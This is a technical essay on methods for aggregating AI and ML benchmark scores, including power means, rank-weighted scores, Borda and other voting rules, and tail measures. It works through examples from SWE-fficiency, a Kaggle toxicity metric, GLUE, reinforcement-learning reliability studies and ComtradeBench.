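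Like a rank-weighted score, the harmonic mean is a weighted average of the scores, but its weights are proportional to $1/x_i$. It gives A's worst task 43% of the weight and B's worst task 21%, whereas linear rank weights give both 33%.

Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, shows that power means are the only summaries that meet seven particular conditions, and that they pass the transfer test from the previous section when the exponent is at most 1. Rank-weighted scores with positive weights also meet most of these conditions. For example, doubling every outcome doubles the score. But they fail the one requiring that a comparison between two systems not depend on the tasks where they tie.

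Suppose system D scores 50 and 80 on two tasks, system E scores 60 and 62, and they tie on a third. With linear weights of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, E leads by 30.3 to 30.0 if both score 0 on the third task, but D leads by 68.3 to 67.3 if both score 100. The tied score changes the ranks, and so the weights, of the other two scores. This can't happen with a power mean (as long as the tied score is positive), because each score adds its own term to the sum. The effect is a drawback of rank weights for benchmarks that contain tasks every system passes or every system fails, since adding or removing such tasks can change the ranking.

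### An exponent of −5 for identity groups

In a 2019 competition on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, entrants built classifiers to detect toxic comments. The organisers used a power mean to discourage classifiers from treating a harmless comment as toxic because it mentions a group of people, such as members of a religion. The dataset had two million comments and more than 3,000 teams took part, according to slides from Data Council, a data-engineering conference.

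MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle competitions that OpenAI adapted for testing AI agents, includes code for the metric. Its basic unit is the AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A quarter of the final score is the AUC on all comments. The other three quarters come from AUCs for nine identity groups, such as women, Muslims and people with a mental illness, on three different selections of comments:

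- only comments that mention the group;
- harmless comments that mention the group, with toxic comments that don't (a low AUC means that the classifier is too suspicious of the group);
- toxic comments that mention the group, with harmless comments that don't (a low AUC means that it misses abuse involving the group).

For each selection, the metric combines the nine AUCs in a power mean with exponent −5. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) describes many fairness measures as power means and notes that this exponent makes the evaluation focus more on lower-performing groups.

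The power mean gives a low-scoring group more weight the further it falls behind. Suppose eight groups have an AUC of 0.95 and one has 0.70. The ordinary mean is 0.922 and the power mean is 0.888. Raising the weak group by 0.01 adds 0.0045 to the power mean, about six times as much as the same improvement for one of the other groups. If the weak group were at 0.90 instead, improving it would raise the power mean only 1.4 times as much as improving another group. So developers have a strong incentive to help a group that is far behind and little reason to close the last small gaps. Linear rank weights would give the worst of the nine groups 20% of the weight whether it scored 0.70 or 0.90.

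### Where zero lies

Adding 100 points to every outcome raises every rank-weighted score by 100, so the order of the systems stays the same. The order can change under a power mean, which depends on the ratios between outcomes, because adding a constant changes those ratios. B beats A by the geometric mean, 75.9 to 73.0. If a different scoring scheme gave every result 100 extra points, A would win by 177.0 to 176.0, because 130 is much closer to 190 in relative terms than 30 is to 90.

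Switching from scores to errors causes a similar problem. Cousins shows that minimising a power mean of losses isn't in general equivalent to maximising any power mean of gains, except for the ordinary mean and the worst case. With rank weights the two are equivalent, because the rank-weighted error is 100 minus the rank-weighted score if the heaviest weights stay on the worst results.

Scores at or near zero cause the most trouble. If A's 30 became a 0, its geometric and harmonic means would both be 0, the same as for a system that failed all five tasks. Negative scores, which normalisation produces when a system does worse than chance, generally have no meaningful power mean. Just above zero, tiny differences in a score can change the mean a lot. If A's score on its weak task fell from 1 to 0.1, its geometric mean would fall from 37.0 to 23.3, while its linear rank-weighted score would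 fall by only 0.3. Cousins argues that because of this instability, no fixed sample size can in general guarantee an accurate estimate of such a summary for every possible set of results.

The geometric mean does have one advantage when tasks use different units. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement on computer performance, describes two computers that each look 5.05 times as fast as the other when their own run times are the reference. This happens, for example, if one computer takes 1 and 1,000 seconds on two programs and the other takes 10 and 100. An arithmetic mean of the relative times favours whichever computer is the reference. With the geometric mean, the computers are equal whichever one is the reference, because changing the reference multiplies every system's geometric mean by the same factor. But running each program once takes 1,001 seconds on the first computer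 and 110 on the second, so it isn't obvious that they should be rated as equal.

### Shortfalls below a target

Besides the interquartile mean, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a measure they call the optimality gap. It is the average amount by which outcomes fall short of a target $\gamma$:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\ \gamma - x_i).$$

A lower value is better, and any score above the target counts as zero shortfall. The paper uses human-level performance as the default target and suggests the measure for cases where improvements beyond the target aren't very important.

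The gap is the share of outcomes below the target multiplied by their average shortfall. With a target of 80, A misses on one task in five, by 50 points, so its gap is 10. B misses on four in five, by an average of 5 points, so its gap is 4. The comparison depends heavily on the target. A and B tie at 87.5, and A does better at any higher target. At 100, the gap is just 100 minus the mean, so it no longer gives bad results extra weight.

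The optimality gap gives equal weight to every point by which a score falls short of $\gamma$, so it is milder than a power mean with a negative exponent. It can also handle scores of zero. If scores can't fall below 0, one outcome can add at most $\gamma/n$ to the gap.

On 55 Atari games, the optimality gap ordered some algorithms differently from the median and interquartile mean. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that newer algorithms had mostly improved on average relative to humans, but seemed to do worse on games where they were still below human level.

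A simpler measure is the share of outcomes above a threshold $\tau$:

$$R(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of outcomes above } \tau}{n}.$$

A's rate is 80% for every threshold from 30 up to just below 88. B's is 100% at a threshold of 70, 60% at 75 and zero at 80. A single threshold can therefore favour either system, so Agarwal and colleagues plot the rate for all thresholds. In their Atari results, the algorithm IQN seemed better than the algorithm Rainbow at thresholds above twice the human level and worse at lower ones. If no score is negative, the optimality gap is the area above this curve, from zero up to the target.

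With n runs, one extreme run can change the rate by at most 1/n. But the rate doesn't measure how bad a failure is, so it can rank systems differently from a tail mean. It also fails the transfer test. At a threshold of 75, moving two points from B's score of 76 to its score of 72 makes the results more even but lowers the rate from 60% to 40%.

### How ten tasks came to dominate SWE-fficiency

*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents 498 tasks from nine Python libraries, including numpy and pandas. In each task, the agent must speed up correct but slow code without failing the library's own tests. A human expert has already done this, and the task's score is the agent's speedup divided by the expert's. If the expert made the code 5 times as fast and the agent made it 1.2 times as fast, the score is 0.24. A patch that fails the tests counts as no speedup. The benchmark's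 final score is the harmonic mean of the 498 task scores.

The designers had good reasons not to count passes and failures. Ma and Reddi (2026), in *SWE-fficiency*, a blog post about the benchmark, point out that an agent that makes code 1.1 times as fast has technically succeeded even if an expert made it 10 times as fast. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues add that the percentage of tasks solved leaves little room to compare systems when it is near 0 or 100, whereas a ratio keeps rising as agents improve, even after they overtake experts.

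The harmonic mean also has a natural interpretation in terms of run time. Each ratio is the expert version's run time divided by the agent version's. If every expert version took one second, the final score would be 498 seconds divided by the total run time of the agent's versions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.225, so its versions would take about 2,213 seconds in total.

A few bad tasks can account for most of that time. The largest expert speedup in the benchmark is about 249,000-fold, so an agent that failed this one task would add 249,000 seconds and score at most 0.002 overall. In November 2025 Ma, Hashemi and colleagues described the metric with no limit on such penalties. A later version of the paper raises every ratio below 0.001 to 0.001, so that near-zero ratios "do not dominate the harmonic mean". Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score rose from 0.041 to 0.116 between the two versions, and Kimi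 K2's from 0.008 to 0.054, although the same percentages of their patches failed, slowed the code down or beat the expert. The floor can't have been the only change, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell, and a floor can only raise scores.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, found that a few tasks still dominate the harmonic mean with the floor in place. For each of eight public submissions, they computed each task's share of the sum of reciprocals, which is its weight in the harmonic mean. Depending on the submission, the ten worst tasks, 2% of the benchmark, carried 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight, and the worst task alone carried 6.3% to 33.6%.

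The 33.6% is for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a ratio of 0.00134 on one task. That task accounts for about 746 of its 2,213 seconds. If Opus 4.5 had matched the expert on that task, its score would have risen from 0.225 to about 0.34. Unlimited further speedups on all 212 tasks where it had already beaten the expert would have left its score below 0.25.

This makes the headline result easy to misread. Ma and Reddi write that the top agents achieved less than 0.23 times the speedup of human experts, but that figure is a harmonic mean. Opus 4.5's median ratio was 0.986, so it nearly matched the expert on a typical task.

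Chen and colleagues raised the floor to 0.5 to see how much the ranking depends on it. Under a harmonic mean, beating the expert by any margin saves less than one unit (one second in the reading above) compared with matching the expert. A bad task can add 999 units at the official floor. With a floor of 0.5, it adds at most one, so the largest penalty is about the same size as the largest reward.

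| Submission | Official score (rank) | Score with floor 0.5 (rank) | Median ratio | Tasks faster than expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 (1) | 0.904 (3) | 0.986 | 212 |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 (2) | 0.867 (5) | 0.950 | 228 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 (3) | 0.952 (1) | 1.006 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 (4) | 0.944 (2) | 1.004 | 259 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.116 (5) | 0.767 (7) | 0.858 | 164 |
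| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.106 (6) | 0.818 (6) | 0.919 | 185 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102 (7) | 0.888 (4) | 0.993 | 235 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.031 (8) | 0.613 (8) | 0.497 | 38 |

Six of the eight submissions change rank, and 8 of the 28 pairs change order. The new order is closer than the old one to the ranking by median ratio.

Chen and colleagues also compared SWE-fficiency with GSO, a similar benchmark of 102 tasks that uses a threshold rate, the share of tasks on which a correct patch is at least as fast as the reference. The two official leaderboards differ on 9 of the 28 pairs. Scoring both benchmarks by GSO's rule reduces this to 6, and scoring both by the harmonic mean increases it to 11. So the scoring rule explains part of the difference, but the tasks also matter.

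The auditors call heavy penalties for severe slowdowns a reasonable choice, but object that the resulting score is hard to interpret, since a difference in rank may reflect broad performance or just a few terrible results. They don't propose 0.5 as the right floor. That floor would treat a patch that is half as fast as the expert's the same as one that fails the tests on a task with a thousandfold expert speedup.

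Ma, Hashemi and colleagues report that the official scores vary by less than 0.5% between measurement runs on the same hardware, but those runs only time the same patches again. Each agent made only one attempt per task, so we don't know whether Opus 4.5 would have failed so badly on a second attempt at the same task. A third of the weight in its score depends on that failure.

How harshly a power mean penalises low scores depends on the range of the scores as well as the exponent. The toxicity metric uses an exponent of −5, but AUCs normally lie between 0.5 and 1, so the worst group's term in the sum can be at most 32 times as large as the best group's. Speedup ratios in SWE-fficiency can differ by a factor of a thousand or more, so their terms can differ by as much even though the harmonic mean's exponent is only −1.

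### What rank weights limit

Linear rank weights would give the ten worst of 498 tasks 4% of the weight, however bad the results were. An evaluator who wanted those tasks to count for 60% could choose steeper weights, but would set them in advance and apply them to every submission. Under the harmonic mean, their share depends on the results, so two submissions' scores can reflect very different numbers of tasks.

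The limit applies only to an outcome's weight, but the outcome's effect on the score also depends on its size. Suppose an agent matches the expert on 497 tasks and is a thousand times slower on one. If we record speedup ratios, the bad task scores 0.001, and with linear rank weights the total falls only from 1 to 0.996. If we record run times relative to the expert's, the bad task scores 1,000. It still gets only 0.4% of the weight, but the total rises from 1 to about 5, and four-fifths of that comes from the one task. An evaluator who uses rank weights therefore still has to decide whether a thousandfold slowdown should count as just another failure or in proportion to its size.

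## What changes when systems are first ranked against one another?

An evaluator can avoid that decision by ranking the systems against one another on each task and then discarding the scores. A thousandfold slowdown on one task can then do no more than put a system last on that task, whether the evaluator recorded speedups or run times. Researchers usually combine the tasks' rankings into one using methods from voting theory, treating tasks as voters and systems as candidates.

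### Mean rank, Borda count and win rate

The simplest method averages each system's between-system ranks, which gives A 1.2 and B 1.8 in the running example. The Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century, gives a system one point for every rival it beats on a task and adds up the points. The mean win rate is the share of all these comparisons that the system wins. If every system attempts every task and no scores tie, all three methods produce the same order. With $m$ systems, one whose mean rank is $\bar r$ beats $m-\bar r$ rivals on an average task, so

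$$\text{win rate} = \frac{m-\bar r}{m-1}.$$

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) describes the mean win rate as widely used and the Borda count as increasingly popular. HELM, Stanford University's suite of language-model evaluations, has used win rates, though Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) leaderboard reports mean scores. MTEB, which tests how well models represent text as lists of numbers, uses the Borda count.

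The main advantage of ranking systems first is that tasks no longer need a common scale. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) gives a made-up example with three systems and six tasks, where lower scores are better. On one task the scores are 10, 13 and 15, and on another they are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The system that scores 10 has the best average because its lead on that task outweighs everything else, but it is the worst of the three on half the tasks, and the Borda count puts it last.

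Ranks also make it possible to combine measures that have no natural common scale. In *VOTE’N’RANK*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues compared seven language models on accuracy, use of computing resources and social bias. DeBERTa had the highest average accuracy, but it needed a lot of computing resources and was mediocre on bias. When they gave the three criteria weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and applied the Borda count within each criterion and then across them, ALBERT came first. Some weighting is unavoidable even with ranks. Without explicit weights, resource use had the most influence because there were four measures of it for every task.

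Ranking discards the size of a failure. If only A and B are compared, A has a mean rank of 1.2 whether it scores 71, 30 or 0 on its weak task. Tiny differences also count as much as large ones, so a system that trails by a tenth of a point on every task gets the same mean rank as one that trails by 50 points.

### Points that fall steeply towards last place

The Borda count treats the step from first place to second the same as the step from fifth to sixth. It is one of the positional scoring rules, which assign points to each place and add them up over the tasks. Viappiani (2019), in *Robust Winner Determination in Positional Scoring Rules with Uncertain Weights*, warns that changing the points assigned to each place often changes the winner. Sports such as Formula One generally use points that drop fastest near the top, which favours occasional winners over consistently decent competitors.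 An evaluator worried about failures would instead want small steps near the top and large ones near the bottom.

The extreme case is the veto rule, which *Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information* (2023) defines as giving one point for every place except the last. A system's total then depends only on how often it comes last. This can disagree completely with ranking systems by their minimum score. A system gets no point for scoring 97 when its rivals score 98 and 99, but it gets one for scoring 5 when a rival scores 4.

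The veto rule also leaves many ties. Ten tasks produce only ten last places, so if 30 systems compete and no scores tie, at least 20 never come last and share the top position. The Threshold rule, one of eight that Rofin and colleagues examine, breaks ties for the top position by counting how often each tied system finishes in the bottom two, then in the bottom three, and so on.

With only two systems, the choice of points makes no difference, since each system finishes either first or last on every task. A comes first on four tasks and B on one, so A wins under every positional rule, including the veto rule.

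### Weak rivals can reverse the order

Now suppose that four weak systems join the comparison and score 50, 51, 52 and 53 on every task, while A's and B's scores stay the same. On the first four tasks, A still ranks first and B second. On the fifth, B still ranks first, but A's score of 30 is now the lowest of six, so A drops from second place to sixth. A's mean rank rises from 1.2 to (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 6)/5 = 2.0, while B's stays at 1.8, so B now leads.

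The veto rule reverses as well. A had one last place to B's four, but the weakest newcomer takes over all four of B's, and A keeps its own. The reversal doesn't happen under every positional rule:

| Rule | Points from first place to sixth | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places only) | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Steepest near the top | 15, 10, 6, 3, 1, 0 | 60 | 55 |
| Borda | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 20 | 21 |
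| Steepest near the bottom | 15, 14, 12, 9, 5, 0 | 60 | 71 |
| Veto | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 5 |

Adding one system reverses the order under the veto rule. Under mean rank, adding three systems produces a tie, and adding a fourth puts B ahead.

Ranking measures the gap between two systems by how many other systems score inside it. A's 42-point deficit on the fifth task now counts as five places because four systems fall within it, while each of its 14- or 15-point leads counts as one place because no system falls within it. If the newcomers had scored 20 to 23 instead, A would have kept its mean rank of 1.2. If they had scored 84 to 87, they would have landed between A and B on the first four tasks, and A would have led with a mean rank of 2.0 to B's 5.8. A mean rank therefore reflects the size of a failure only to the extent that other systems score within the gap.

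A rank-weighted score has no such dependence. A gets 70.1 and B gets 74.7 whoever else takes part, provided that the reference points for normalisation don't come from the same group of systems. (If the upper reference is the best result so far, a strong newcomer can change everyone's score.)

### How often this happens on real benchmarks

Gordienko and colleagues found similar reversals in HELM's results on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. For high-school world history, they took 15 models and averaged each model's places on accuracy, speed and brevity. Claude-3-Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Claude-3-Opus dropped a place on speed while GPT-3.5 lost none, and GPT-3.5 finished ahead of Claude-3-Opus. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.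 This ranking combines three metrics instead of many tasks, so each place matters more than it would on a large benchmark.

Rofin and colleagues counted reversals on GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding for which they had 30 systems. They started with two random systems, added the others one at a time, and noted how often a new system changed the order of those already ranked. Over 50 repetitions, this happened an average of about eight times per repetition under the Borda count and never under the mean score.

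Some dependence on rivals is hard to escape if the evaluator uses only rankings. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, adapt a famous theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow. With at least three tasks and three systems, no rule based only on rankings can do all of the following:

- produce a complete order for every possible set of task rankings;
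- put one system above another whenever every task does;
- prevent any single task from dictating the order;
- order two systems in a way that doesn't depend on which others take part.

Comparing systems only in pairs shows what happens without the first condition. If the system that wins on more tasks (or metrics) ranks higher, A beats B by four to one whether or not the weak newcomers are included. But with three or more systems, the comparisons can form a circle. On MMLU's formal logic questions, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues found such circles in 51 of the 57 subjects when they searched over triples of accuracy and efficiency metrics. They also found many combinations of models and metrics whose rankings are structured enough to rule out circles, so an evaluator can check for the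 problem before choosing a rule. Even without circles, pairwise majority is a poor test of robustness, because A would still win four to one however badly it failed on the fifth task.

Zhang and Hardt also measured how unstable existing benchmarks are. For 11 benchmarks that use rankings, they looked for the largest change in order they could cause by adding other models. For seven that average scores, they altered tasks without changing the models' order on each task, for example by making some labels random, which shrinks the differences between scores. In both groups, benchmarks whose tasks disagreed more about the order of the models were less stable. This is a drawback for robustness testing, where an evaluator wants tasks that expose different weaknesses. It also means that averaging scores instead of ranks doesn't remove the instability, because the result no longer depends on which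 other models are included but does depend on how widely each task spreads its scores.

Organisers can limit the problem by controlling who enters. Viappiani notes that positional rules aren't clone-proof, meaning that near-copies of one candidate can change the result, so the four weak newcomers could all be versions of a single model. (Duplicating a task changes the votes as well, as does training a model on the benchmark's tasks, which Gordienko and colleagues, in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, analyse as a form of vote manipulation.)

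### How well ranks resist corrupted tasks

Ranks do better when the scores are unreliable. Colombo and colleagues simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks with 20 test items each. On a normal task, each system scored on average $\varphi$ points more than the next weaker one, where $\varphi$ is between 0 and 1, with random noise added to the scores. They corrupted a task by reversing the true order, so that the best system tended to score lowest. They measured error as the share of system pairs that the final ranking put in the wrong order. The table gives the number of corrupted tasks at which the error reached 0.75, for three values of $\varphi$.

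| Method | Corrupted tasks out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Mean score | 2, 3 and 5 |
| Borda count over all test items at once | 5, 7 and 10 |
| Borda count within each task, then over tasks | 10, 11 and 11 |

The two-stage method tolerates the largest share of wrong tasks because each task contributes one complete ranking, no matter how large or consistent its score differences are. About half the tasks have to be wrong before they outweigh the rest.

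The mean's poor result is largely due to the design of the simulation. Neighbouring systems differ by an average of one point on a corrupted task, but only $\varphi$ on a normal one. If $\varphi$ is 0.2, one corrupted task moves the mean as much as five normal tasks, so four corrupted tasks are enough to reverse the expected order. If $\varphi$ were 1, it would take more than ten. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ranking is robust to tasks whose scores are both wrong and unusually spread out, but it doesn't show that the mean fails whenever a few tasks are wrong.

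The simulation also didn't include any real weaknesses. Every system had the same average score on all normal tasks, so a surprising result could only be noise or corruption. That assumption suits a search for the best system overall, but it excludes a system like A.

### What happened when researchers re-ranked existing benchmarks

In published results, replacing the mean with the Borda count often changes little near the top of the ranking. Colombo and colleagues applied both methods to GLUE, its harder successor SuperGLUE, and XTREME, a multilingual benchmark. The methods agreed on the best system each time, and the correlation between the full rankings was between 0.82 and 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some systems moved more, such as the one on XTREME that ranked third by mean score but sixth by Borda count. When tasks were dropped at random, the Borda ranking changed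 less than the mean ranking.

Rofin and colleagues found the same seven systems at the top of GLUE under the mean and the Borda count. The correlation between the two full rankings was 0.41, much lower than the 0.92 Colombo and colleagues found. The difference may come partly from which systems each team included, since Rofin and colleagues used 30 and Colombo and colleagues used 105.

Other voting rules had a more striking effect on the human baseline, which is people's score on the same tasks. Humans ranked 15th on GLUE by mean score, but second under both plurality and the Dowdall rule, which gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Both rules ranked humans first on SuperGLUE. Rofin and colleagues suggest that models may not have overtaken people on these benchmarks as clearly as it seemed from the mean scores.

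That is a fair warning about averages, but it isn't evidence that humans were more robust. Plurality and Dowdall give most of their points for first places, and humans were best on several GLUE tasks. Under the Borda count, which gives more credit for middling places, humans stayed outside the top seven. Plurality and Dowdall would also favour A over B in the six-system comparison. The Threshold rule comes closer to the aim of tail weighting, and Rofin and colleagues recommend it to users who want few weak results. Its winners were StructBERT+CLEVER and T5+UDG, because they came last least often.

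### Resisting a bad score or responding to it

People who call ranks more robust than averages mean it in the statistical sense that unusual scores affect them less, as with the interquartile mean. A tail-weighted score, however, is meant to respond strongly to unusual scores, because they may be the failures the evaluator is looking for.

Suppose a logging error turns B's 72 into −1,000. B's mean drops from 76 to about −138, and its rank-weighted score with linear weights drops from 74.7 to about −283. In the six-system comparison, its mean rank goes from 1.8 to 2.8, the same as if the error had produced a 0. With $m$ systems and $n$ tasks, one task can change a mean rank by at most $(m-1)/n$ places, which is one place here. Ranking limits the error's effect but doesn't eliminate it, since A overtakes B again. If the −1,000 were real, though, for example because an agent had lost a customer's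 money, this limit would hide the most important result in the table.

Whether a summary should limit the effect of a bad score depends on whether the fault is in the test or in the system. An evaluator may not be able to tell from the scores alone, but can repeat the run, read the transcript or check whether other systems got equally strange results on the task. Once the broken tests are removed, there is less reason to limit the effect of bad scores.

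Tail weights can also be applied to the ranks themselves. *Finding a Collective Set of Items* (2014) describes rank-dependent scoring rules, which sort the points that a candidate gets from the voters and then take an ordered weighted average. In the six-system comparison, A's Borda points are 0, 5, 5, 5 and 5, and B's are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5. B leads by 4.2 to 4.0 on the unweighted average and by 4.1 to 3.3 with linear weights. But if A and B are the only entrants, A still wins, so the result under this rule also depends on which other systems are included.

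An evaluator could remove that dependence by choosing a fixed panel of reference systems and recording what share of the panel each system beats on each task. New entrants then wouldn't change older results, and the tasks still wouldn't need a common scale. With the four weak systems as the panel, A gets 100% on four tasks and 0% on the fifth, and B gets 100% on all five. But these shares don't reflect differences between scores that are all above the panel's range or all below it. A would get 0% on the fifth task for any score below 50, and its higher scores on the first four tasks give it no advantage over B.

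## What do a system's worst runs reveal?

Repeating a task helps show whether a bad score was bad luck, because a fluke should rarely recur. But repetition alone can't distinguish a weak system from a faulty test, since a broken scoring script produces the same error every time.

### Repeated training runs

In reinforcement learning, training the same algorithm twice can produce one agent that works and one that doesn't. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) separated two aspects of this variability. Dispersion is how widely results spread, which they measured as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Risk is how bad the low end is, which they measured with a tail mean. They measured both within a training run, across training runs, and across repeated attempts by a trained agent.

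They trained five algorithms 30 times each on a set of simulated-robot tasks. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance and were about equal, but SAC did better on every reliability measure during training. After training, both did relatively poorly on reliability despite their high medians. On 60 Atari games, the algorithm Rainbow had a significantly higher median than IQN, while IQN did better on many of the reliability measures, though not always significantly.

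The Atari data had only five training runs per game, so the mean of the worst fifth is just the worst run. Chan and colleagues divided each measure by the algorithm's own level or range of performance, ranked the algorithms against each other on each task, and then averaged the ranks over tasks. Their rankings therefore compare how reliable the algorithms were relative to their own performance, not how low their worst runs fell.

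Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) used many more runs in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, training SAC and another common algorithm, PPO, 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. About two-thirds of the resulting distributions differed significantly from a normal distribution in a statistical test. Some had a long tail on one side, and others had two peaks.

On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of the PPO runs failed with scores around zero. The usual summary, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, didn't extend far enough to include them. A simplified case shows why. Suppose a share $q$ of runs scores 0 and the rest score $s$. The lower end of the interval is then

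$$(1-q)\,s - s\sqrt{q(1-q)},$$

which is above zero whenever $q$ is less than one half. The interval therefore excludes the failed runs whenever they are a minority. With $q = 0.3$, it runs from $0.24s$ to $1.16s$. The interquartile mean is $0.9s$, which also gives little hint of the problem, whereas the mean of the worst 30% is 0.

Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a share of the task's full range of scores. This would include the pendulum failures, and it depends less on a single extreme run than the minimum does. But it measures only spread, so an algorithm that failed every time would get a perfect score of zero. It can also miss a failure that happens in fewer than 5% of runs.

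Thirty failures in a hundred runs are too many to dismiss as a fluke, so PPO was unreliable on this task with these settings. A successfully trained agent may still be reliable. A developer who trains in simulation can test the finished agents and discard the failures, so bad runs mainly waste computing time. Tanaka and Mahmood are more concerned with agents that learn while operating in the real world, where nobody can discard a bad run. Language-model agents are similar, because each user's request starts a new run.

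### Fifty runs per model on ComtradeBench

ComtradeBench tests whether language-model agents can download pages of records from a mock trade-statistics service, retry when the service fails, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned data. In the original version, the harness, which is the software that connects a model to its tools, did nearly all of this work. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, report that Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100 on that version, while a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scorer checked the format of a submission and the agent's own report, so invented records scored as high as correct ones.

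Zhang and colleagues gave these decisions to the model and compared each submission with the true records. They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of submitted records that are correct and the share of true records that the agent submitted. They ran eight models on five tasks with ten seeds each, where the seed fixes the data and the faults. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Mean | Mean of worst fifth | Worst run | Runs above 0.9 |
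|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.974 | 0.869 | 0.824 | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0.720 | 0 | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.799 | 0.787 | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 0.805 | 0.320 | 0 | 48% |

The mean scores of GPT-5 and Haiku 4.5 differ by only 0.006, but Haiku's mean over its worst fifth of runs is 0.079 higher. GPT-5 has a larger share of runs above 0.9. Both models scored perfectly on three tasks and about 0.8 on a fourth, so the differences come from the fifth task, which mixes several kinds of fault. Haiku scored 0.82 on it every time, while GPT-5 scored 1 in six runs, 0.81 in three and 0 in one.

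GPT-5 trails Haiku in the tail only because of that single zero. If the run had scored 0.81 instead, the mean of GPT-5's worst fifth would be 0.801, slightly above Haiku's. Haiku also leads under linear rank weights, by 0.879 to 0.876, but GPT-5 would score 0.908 without the failure.

One failure in ten is weak evidence that GPT-5 is more fragile. If its true failure rate on this task were 10%, about 35% of ten-run batches would contain no failure at all, and Haiku's ten runs could be such a batch. The two models also ran under different settings. Haiku ran at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the deliberate randomness from a model's output. GPT-5 doesn't accept that setting, so it ran with its provider's default. Some of Haiku's steadiness may therefore come from the setting. (Fable 5 also ran at its default and never collapsed, so default randomness doesn't make such failures inevitable.)

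The pooled tail also contains limited information about unusually bad runs. All ten of Haiku's worst results, and nine of GPT-5's, come from the task on which both usually score 0.8. In that task, the contents of a page can change between requests, and both models regularly miss a third of the records, so these results are ordinary runs on a hard task. To find unusual runs, an evaluator has to sort the results within each task.

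### Why GPT-4o failed on half its attempts

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, ranked fifth of eight by mean score. On the task about duplicate records, it scored 1 in four runs and 0 in six. Its results on the other four tasks were almost identical to Haiku's, so this one task accounts for nearly the whole gap between them.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the task 30 times and read the transcripts. GPT-4o succeeded 14 times, close to the original rate. In every run, the agent first requested page 0, which the service rejected because its page numbers start at 1. In the successful runs, the agent tried page 1 after three or four rejections. In the 16 failures, it repeated the same request between four and nine times, then gave up and submitted an empty dataset with an accurate note that it couldn't fetch the data.

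After the replication, chance is an unlikely explanation for the high failure rate, but it may still determine which runs fail. The prompts and the first request were the same in all 30 runs, and the agent hadn't yet received any records, so the seeded data can't explain why it eventually tried page 1 in some runs and not in others. The difference probably came from small variations in the model's output, which can occur even at a temperature of 0.

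The transcripts also show that GPT-4o often fails to recover from a rejected request. It removed duplicates perfectly whenever it had any data, so the failures aren't evidence that it is bad at that task. The harness contributed to the failures, because the rejection carried the same flag recommending a retry as temporary faults did. But Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Haiku 4.5 all solved the task ten times out of ten with the same service, and real services also return misleading errors. Running the task again without the flag would show how much of the failure rate depends on it.

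### Worst results that come from the test

In other cases, the test itself caused most of the bad results. Zhang and colleagues dropped a sixth task after finding that no model could do it properly. It required the agent to submit 750 rows in one message, but the limit on output length capped F1 at about 0.26 for ordinary models and 0.46 for reasoning models. The six models they tried averaged between 0 and 0.13. If they had kept the task, it would have supplied ten of the twelve runs in the worst fifth for each of the four best models.

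A limit on the number of requests had a similar effect in another experiment. Agents had eight requests to download five pages, and in one condition they lost three requests partway through. With no requests to spare, they lost a page to each fault whether they retried or moved on. GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B collected the same share of the records on all 20 seeds, and Sonnet 4.6 differed on only one. But the share varied a lot between seeds, for example from 0.53 on one to 0.85 on another. A low result reflected an unlucky sequence of faults that the agent could not have offset. This is a good reason to test all systems on the same seeds, because if they all do badly on one, the cause probably isn't a weakness of any particular system.

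A score of zero can also have different causes for different systems. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0 in all 50 runs of the main experiment, but it collected about 83% of the records when the harness handled the page-by-page downloading and wrote the final file. It scored 0 mainly because it couldn't submit a long dataset, which matters for some uses but has little to do with recovering from faults.

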